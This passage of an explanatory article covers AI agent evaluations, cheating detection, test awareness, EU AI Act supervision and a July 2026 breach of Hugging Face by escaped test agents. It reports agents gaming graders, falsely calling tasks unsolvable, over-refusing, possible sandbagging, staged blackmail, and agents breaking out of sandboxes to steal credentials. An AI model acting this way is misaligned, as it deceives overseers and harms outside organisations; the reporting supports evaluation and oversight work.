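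3. The model reads the result and writes its next command. This continues until the agent finishes or has used 2.5 million tokens.
4. The scorer checks whether the agent submitted the right flag, and records a pass or a fail.
5. The log keeps the whole transcript.

The researchers ran each task ten times, which made 400 attempts.

A sandbox's safety depends on its settings. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

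### Who uses Inspect and what it saves them

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs its evaluations on Inspect. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect. According to AISI, companies and other governments' institutions also use Inspect. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, gave up its in-house software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build.

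AISI has also published more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect, and over 240 people have contributed to the main program. In June 2026, AISI released a guide to the rest of its technical set-up, including how to run untrusted code safely and keep track of calls to model providers. It says most teams build such set-ups from scratch and rarely document them.

Shared software also makes results easier to check, since a second team can run the same evaluation with the same settings. But a fault in a popular evaluation will affect everyone who uses it. AISI also used a private set of tasks for its own study of hacking agents. Keeping tasks private makes sense, because a model trained on the answers would score too high, but outsiders who can read Inspect's code then can't repeat the tests that governments care about most.

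### How much ten runs can show

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

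Ten runs are too few to show that the model became twice as good. If its true success rate were 30 percent, ten runs would produce five or more successes about 15 percent of the time, and one or none about as often.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, includes every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

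Here p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of runs. The square root is the typical size of a chance fluctuation if the true rate is p. The factor 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval, meaning that a tester who used this method again and again would capture the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

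For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval runs from 11 to 60 percent. The lower end is 11 percent because, at that true rate, ten runs would produce 1.1 successes on average, with a typical fluctuation of about 1, so three successes would be about two fluctuations above the average.

| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
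| Mythos Preview, newer version, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Invented example, 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| Invented example, 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–69% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31 to 60 percent. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. The two versions had nine successes between them in 20 runs. If they were equally good, the newer version would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18 percent of the time. The runs therefore don't establish whether the newer version is better at this task. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

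Other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while the first version had failed to complete it. AISI also counts the steps a model completes. This uses more of the information in each run, because an agent that fails at step 31 has done much better than one that fails at step 3. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI's chart shows the best and worst runs for each model but no confidence interval for the averages.

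The first row of the table matters most for safety, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate above 25 percent. That would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

More runs cost money, and each run of The Last Ones used up to 100 million tokens. AISI has released a tool called optstop that assigns more runs where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. But even 1,000 runs would only show how well a model attacks this network, which is one of two that AISI has. Only six tasks in AISI's separate set of shorter tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so its estimates for long tasks depend heavily on whether those six happen to suit AI.

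Pass rates also depend on the token limit, so they are hard to interpret without it. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the shorter tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do.

### Why a pass rate can mislead

An early AISI study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, examined what agents did in 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The agents used nine different models, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

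Many failures had little to do with skill. One agent refused to do the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30 percent. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, saying in about 30 percent of their messages that the task was impossible with the information provided. AISI had told the agents to use a tool at every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time.

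Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, refuses 30 and completes 35. Its pass rate is 35 percent, but it completed half of the 70 tasks it tried. The 50 percent figure is probably the better estimate for a regulator who wants to know what the model could do for a criminal who gets round its refusals, provided that the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. The 35 percent figure is more useful to a company that wants to use the model to test its own defences.

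Bugs can also lower a pass rate, for instance when the sandbox lacks a tool the agent needs. Two agents with the same pass rate can differ in how safe they are, because one may misreport its progress or take disruptive actions.

### How Inspect Scout searches transcripts

Nobody can read thousands of novel-length transcripts, so AISI worked with Meridian Labs, a firm founded by Inspect's creator, on a companion program called Inspect Scout. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that the program applies "scanners" to transcripts. A scanner takes part of a transcript and returns a short result, such as whether the agent refused the task. Some scanners search for words, while others have a language model read the text.

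Dubois and colleagues, from AISI, CAISI, METR and several universities and research organisations, explain how to build a scanner that people can trust. Their example is a search for refusals in the Cybench runs, where one model scored lower than they expected.

They first prepared the logs, removing empty and incomplete runs and putting the rest into a common format. Then they read a sample. In some of the low-scoring runs, the agent had refused to take important steps, often calling them too dangerous. A quick scanner that searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these cases, but it missed refusals that were worded differently.

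So the researchers wrote a scanner that gives a language model the whole transcript and has it choose between four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, where the agent never attempts the task. In early trials on 10 or 20 transcripts, the scanner's model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers had to reword the instructions.

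Next they compared the scanner with human labels on 400 samples. It chose the same one of the four categories as the human 99.0 percent of the time. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of flagged transcripts that contain a refusal with the share of refusals that the scanner flags.

The researchers found that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the sandbox was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

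The 99 percent figure is best treated as an illustration, because one researcher labelled the transcripts and the paper is inconsistent about which model scanned them and how many there were. Refusal is also fairly easy to recognise. For a subjective quality such as harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters who don't know the scanner's results. They also recommend checking some transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, to find cases it missed. Anyone who revises a definition after studying the labelled examples should ideally test it on new ones, because a scanner can end up fitted to the cases its designer has already seen.

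The researchers still don't know how many labelled transcripts are enough to validate a scanner, or how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer. Language models used as graders also tend to favour long answers and sometimes prefer text from models similar to themselves, so a tester has to repeat the validation whenever she changes the scanner's model.

### How CAISI searched its own tests for cheating

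A pass can be as misleading as a failure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), describe how CAISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had passed without showing the skill being tested. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The definition concerns whether the score is still valid, not what the model understood or intended.

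CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without fulfilling the task's purpose.

The search tool, which CAISI built on Inspect, gives each transcript to three language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models also get the intended solution, the original score and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

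| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Kind of cheating | Minimum share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find hidden flags | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploit a known software flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

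These are minimum figures because the reviewers may have missed cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

The cases were also unevenly spread, which the averages don't show. CAISI found grader gaming on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That was 1 percent of the model's 498 tasks, enough to change the order of two models with nearly equal scores. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models had exploited the same few of the 15 tasks, which suggests that those tasks needed repair.

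Human checking was essential because successful cheating was so rare that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real finds, as with watermark detectors. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with software reviewers that flag too many cases anyway, since people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the software never showed them. CAISI kept the human labels to test later versions of the tool against them. The software reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution.

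The search also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. Some left out rules that CAISI meant to enforce, and others forbade things that a human expert would reasonably do. CAISI rewrote them, which reduced false alarms.

In July 2026, AISI published a similar study of its own cyber tests, which found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, while CAISI's figures count successful cheating, so comparing the two wouldn't show that models had become worse. AISI's rates are more precise than the results from ten runs because its samples are larger. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 11 to 18 percent if the runs are independent.

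It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work NIST summarises, found that more capable models generally did cheat more, but they used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Both results could be right, since the settings differed.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Readers cannot check this unless they can see the transcripts. AISI also warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time for such reviews. Cheating had already seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

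### Whether models recognise tests

Another realistic objection is that a model might notice it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, and that the agent had worked out AISI's name despite the institute's initial countermeasures. Sometimes the clue is in the test itself. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour, had revealed to models that they were being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later.

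When a model recognises that it is being tested, reassuring results become much less reliable than alarming ones. A model that completes a 32-step attack without cheating is able to carry it out, whether or not it suspected a test. But a model that fails might be hiding its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging, and a model that behaves well might do so only under observation. In *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS summarises AISI's first report on trends, saying that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of models trying it spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, since successful sandbagging would look like ordinary failure.

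Evaluators have responded by looking for signs that a model recognises a test. Inspect Scout includes a scanner that reports whether a model seemed aware of being tested and cites the passages that suggest it. The scanner can only find suspicions that show in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing how often models mention tests during evaluations and in real use, because a model that often mentions them in real use may not have recognised the evaluation. They list how best to detect awareness as one of the field's unsolved problems.

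Critics also complain that some tests are too contrived to reveal much about normal behaviour. A well-known example is an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios. Lynch, one of the researchers, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the scenarios closed off a model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He argued that this was different from telling the model to do harm, because it could always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the researchers had been very open that this was a stress test and didn't represent normal use. These defences are fair if the study is taken as showing that such behaviour is possible, but they don't help anyone estimate how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

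Tests of hacking skill have a similar limitation. The Last Ones has no defenders and few of the security tools a company might use, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI's answer is to build harder test networks with active monitoring and defenders. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. That is some evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it doesn't show that the tests were wrong about what the model can do.

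### How national institutes agree on methods

Two governments can test the same model and get different scores because they used different prompts, token limits or sandboxes. During its search for cheating, CAISI learned that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was not clear about which setup to use, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that others had published.

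Institutes from ten governments try to prevent such mismatches through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It was later renamed to reflect a narrower focus on measurement, and the UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

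The network completed its first joint guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring, and it mentions both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as sources of such tests. It recommends that evaluators write down exactly what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, then read some of its questions to check that they measure it. The Sally-Anne example shows why this check is needed. The guidance also recommends avoiding benchmarks on which all the best models get nearly full marks, because such benchmarks can't distinguish between those models.

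Under the guidance, evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to find out. A company choosing between two chatbots for its staff may want identical prompts, but a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the prompt that works best for each model. The regulator should also record every change, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. When software does the scoring, the network wants evaluators to check it against human judgments on a representative sample.

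This guidance does not cover agents, although most of the difficult problems with sandboxes, token limits and cheating arise with them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next. Some members already test agents together. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading closed US models on cyber skills.

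Members have also written about what evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for dangerous details and test questions that could leak into training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), calls good reporting a precondition for meaningful oversight. For an agent test, a useful report would give the number of runs, the confidence interval, the token limit, the agent's tools and internet access, and how the evaluators checked the transcripts. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which would let outsiders look for mistakes while the other tasks stay secret.

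## The European Union's supervision of general-purpose models

Government institutes such as AISI mostly rely on developers' permission to test new models, but the European Commission can require access. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

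The AI Act puts the strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control over AI as examples. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

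These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### The model documentation form

Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Most do this under a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show compliance until formal standards exist, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

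The code includes a standard form on which the provider records the model's size and design, how it trained the model, where the training data came from, how much computing power and energy the training used, and how customers may use the model. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

The Office can check some of these figures against each other. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, so

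C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be above it. If the form gave 20 trillion tokens but only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the Office would have good reason to ask questions. There might be an innocent answer, since some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. And a provider that understated both the data and the computing power would pass this check, so the Office would need records from the data centre to catch it.

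### The public summary of training content

Every provider also has to publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. The Commission presented a template in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models*. Providers use it to list the main datasets and the web domains from which they copied the most material, and to state whether they used customers' data or text written by other AI models. They also use it to explain how they respected website owners' opt-outs from having their content used.

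The training data summary gives only very rough amounts. For text, the provider picks one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. For web domains, a large company lists only the top 10 percent by amount of content. A novelist could learn from the summary that a site with pirated books was among the sources, but not whether the model had trained on her novel.

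The AI Act's preamble says that the AI Office should check whether a provider has met its duties without assessing the training data work by work, so the Office won't find out for a rights holder whether her work was used. In practice, the Office has had a more basic problem because many companies published little or no information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

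### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main models. Its researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company says how much computing power it used in training, and give one point for each yes. Companies can submit their own answers with supporting evidence. If a company doesn't, the researchers look for the answers in public documents.

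*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, compared with 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI, 31 for Meta and 18 for Mistral, the leading French developer. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened once people were using their models.

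Companies' average openness score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. That overstates the decline in openness, because the researchers had changed the questions and added several secretive companies. But changes in the list of companies can't explain why Meta's score roughly halved or why Mistral's fell from 55.

The Index counts disclosures but doesn't test whether they are true. It also can't count what companies tell the AI Office in confidence. Still, the documentation form covers several of the areas where companies score lowest, so the Office should now be able to learn a good deal that the public can't.

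### The safety and security report

Providers of models with systemic risk have more to report. Under the code, they write a framework that sets out when they will test a model, which risks they will look for and how they will reduce them. They must do this before releasing the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For each model, they then send the Office a report with the results and their reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable.

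According to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), the report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop or test other models, and which techniques it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months. Companies don't normally tell the public this much.

The framework must name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Those responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Office can easily check an organisation chart, but it would have to see internal messages or talk to staff to know whether the person in charge of assurance could actually delay a launch.

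Because most of the results in the report come from the company's own tests, the code also requires tests by qualified, independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. A company could use the second exception to avoid independent testing by offering evaluators poor terms, so the Office should ask which evaluators it approached and why they refused.

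### The requests of August 2026

If the Office needs more than these documents, it can send a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Office wants and set a deadline.

The Office sent its first requests in August 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Some developers didn't get this request because the Office had already been in close contact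 with them.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered informal questions. The Commission didn't name the companies, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits Virkkunen's remark to Euractiv that the Commission had acted that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right for all the requests, since Euractiv and Borak had reported on them by 26 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE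 réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

It is harder to say how binding the requests were. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a model's provider "shall supply" the requested information, so the companies had to reply. Mondaq says that nobody has to answer a simple request, but that passage is about AI systems, such as chatbots, for which the Act has separate rules. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine. The Act's text seems to allow a fine for ignoring the first request too, but the Commission would probably send a second one before fining a company.

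A company can also be fined for a false or incomplete answer, but the Office first has to notice that something is wrong. It can compare the companies' answers with those of the evaluators they hired, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models. If a developer claims that it gave evaluators a month with a model and the evaluators say they had four days, the Office knows to investigate the discrepancy.

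### Testing a model itself

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has collected isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can hire outside experts to do the evaluation.

The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. An API on its own gives only black-box access. The Act doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include running tests on a model's internals. A company might well contest such a demand because of the security risk.

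The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers say, according to etailment, which cites the German news site Heise. The Commission hasn't published details. The security of the tests depends heavily on where the model runs. If the Office sends questions to the company's servers, the company can see them and could prepare for the next round. If the model runs on the Office's computers, the questions stay secret, but the Office has to protect the model's weights from thieves and foreign governments.

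The Office also needs people who can run difficult tests. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office can also draw on the panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. It has invited bids for technical help, including a contract to test the safety of AI agents, according to the European Commission. This is a reasonable start, but outside contractors will need the same kind of independence that the Office expects of the companies' evaluators.

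### Orders and fines

If the Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require a provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of a year's revenue.

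The same maximum penalty applies to a company that refuses to give access to its model. If the penalty for refusing were lower, a company with a dangerous model might choose to refuse. In New York, by contrast, it can be cheaper for an employer to risk a fine than to publish a bad audit.

The Commission hopes to use these powers rarely. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice". Such talks can fix a problem much faster than a legal case. But outsiders can't tell whether the Office got what it asked for, and journalists will learn little about which companies have fallen short until the Commission takes formal action.

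### Scoring the external evaluators

A company that has to hire an independent evaluator may be tempted to choose a lenient one. The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the idea to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, in October.

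To be qualified, an evaluator should know both the subject and how to test models. For example, someone who tests whether a model could help make a virus needs to understand virology to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. The evaluator should also be independent, with its management, finances and operations free from the provider's influence.

The experts liked the proposal overall but had questions and concerns, and they suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Financial independence is especially difficult because there are few developers of advanced models, so an evaluator may depend on two or three of them for most of its income even if none owns a share in it. An evaluator that takes no money from developers needs another source of funding, such as a government or a charity. The Office could at least make this dependence visible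 by publishing evaluators' scores. So far it has spoken only of communicating "parts of" the scoring system, and it says its views may change.

An evaluator's high score wouldn't make a particular test reliable, because an excellent evaluator with a weekend and black-box access may find less than a mediocre one with two months and the model's weights. The August requests included questions about access, and the Office would need to consider the answers alongside any score. The requirements also apply only to evaluators that companies hire and, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), not to the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to test a model.

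### Turning the law into tests

The Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which no program can measure directly. Researchers have tried to address this by testing models and by checking documents.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates six principles behind the EU AI Act, such as transparency and fairness, into 18 technical requirements and uses existing benchmarks to measure them. One robustness test, for example, checks whether a model still answers correctly when the prompt contains typing errors. Tests on 12 language models showed weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The software is open source, so anyone can run the tests on another model.

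Translating the Act's requirements into benchmarks loses a lot. For copyright, COMPL-AI checks whether a model will reproduce passages from copyrighted books, whereas the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out. A model could pass the test even if its developer ignored every opt-out. Another model might reproduce a famous passage because thousands of websites quote it lawfully. Similarly, a security benchmark can show whether a hostile prompt gets round a model's instructions, but not whether someone could steal the weights from the developer's premises, which was one of the Office's concerns in August.

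*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes benchmarks for systemic risk as still in development. It proposes combining them with measures of a model's capabilities. This makes sense because a weak model that agrees to plan a cyberattack may be less dangerous than a very capable one that nearly always refuses.

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) describe PASTA, a tool that checks documents instead and is meant for small teams without a lawyer. The developer fills in a model card, a structured description of the system. This took the 12 people in their study 28 minutes on average. The software splits each law into short sections, discards those irrelevant to the system and has a language model compare the rest with the card. It then shows the likely violations on a colour-coded map and suggests changes. Checking a system against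 five laws and bills, including the AI Act, takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

Yang and colleagues compared PASTA's scores with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.76 for whether a section of law was relevant and 0.63 for how serious a violation was, where 1 would mean that PASTA and the experts ranked the cases in the same order. Yang and colleagues call this close agreement. That seems too strong for the second figure, because PASTA could still often rank a minor violation above a serious one. The scores are good enough for a developer who wants a list of issues to discuss with a lawyer, but not for a regulator deciding on a fine.

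PASTA also depends on the card being accurate. If a developer writes that it removed personal data from the training set, PASTA can assess whether that would satisfy the law, but not whether the developer did it. COMPL-AI tests the model but does not examine the company, so an auditor who used both would still have to visit it in person.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The incidents that prompted the August requests happened while companies were testing their models, and some of the models were unreleased. It isn't clear that the Act applies to such tests.

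Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face probably fell outside the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports cep's conclusion, because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

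However, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, but the model entered another organisation's servers.

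Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, considers the related case of a company that uses a model internally without releasing it. A developer's staff might, for example, use an unreleased model every day to write the code for its successor. The Act's preamble says a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. On this reading, the developer would have duties even though no customer had ever used the model.

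The developer might reply that it was doing research. The Act exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, which it does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's law on chemicals, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture. Under that distinction, training a small model to study how deception arises would be science, while using a powerful model to build the next commercial one would be product development. The comparison is sensible, but a court could instead look to the EU's data protection law, which, as Pistillo notes, takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work.

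It is also unclear whether the Act covers a company's internal model outside the EU. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, and an American company could keep its internal model in California. Pistillo suggests other ways the Act could apply, such as the rule that covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but these are less direct.

Even Pistillo thinks that testing a model before any internal use is probably exempt. This seems the best reading of the text, at least for a model that the company never releases and keeps inside its test environment. If the company plans to release the model, the code's safety duties also cover its development. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office may learn of a model well before the public does.

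For now, the Office can partly work around this problem by asking about the company instead of the model. A provider with advanced models on the European market has to explain how it secures and tests them, and the same staff and sandboxes probably handle its unreleased models. But if an incident involves only an escaped research model, the Office may have to rely on the developer to volunteer what happened. Lawmakers could close this gap by copying California, whose law on advanced AI expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

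## Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led EU lawyers to debate escaped research models. It also shows which records an investigator needs after AI agents cause harm. OpenAI was testing two of its models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Agents in the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and read five datasets that seem to be connected with such tests.

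### What each investigator had to work with

Hugging Face had its own server logs and retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to search more than 17,000 recorded events. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The search took hours instead of days, but it didn't reveal whose agents these were or which model they used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

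OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own server records, but at first it didn't know its agents were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. According to OpenAI, the companies compared records and realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

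OpenAI could have caught the agents earlier. An alert on 27 June led its responders to a message board that agents had improvised inside a software store, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

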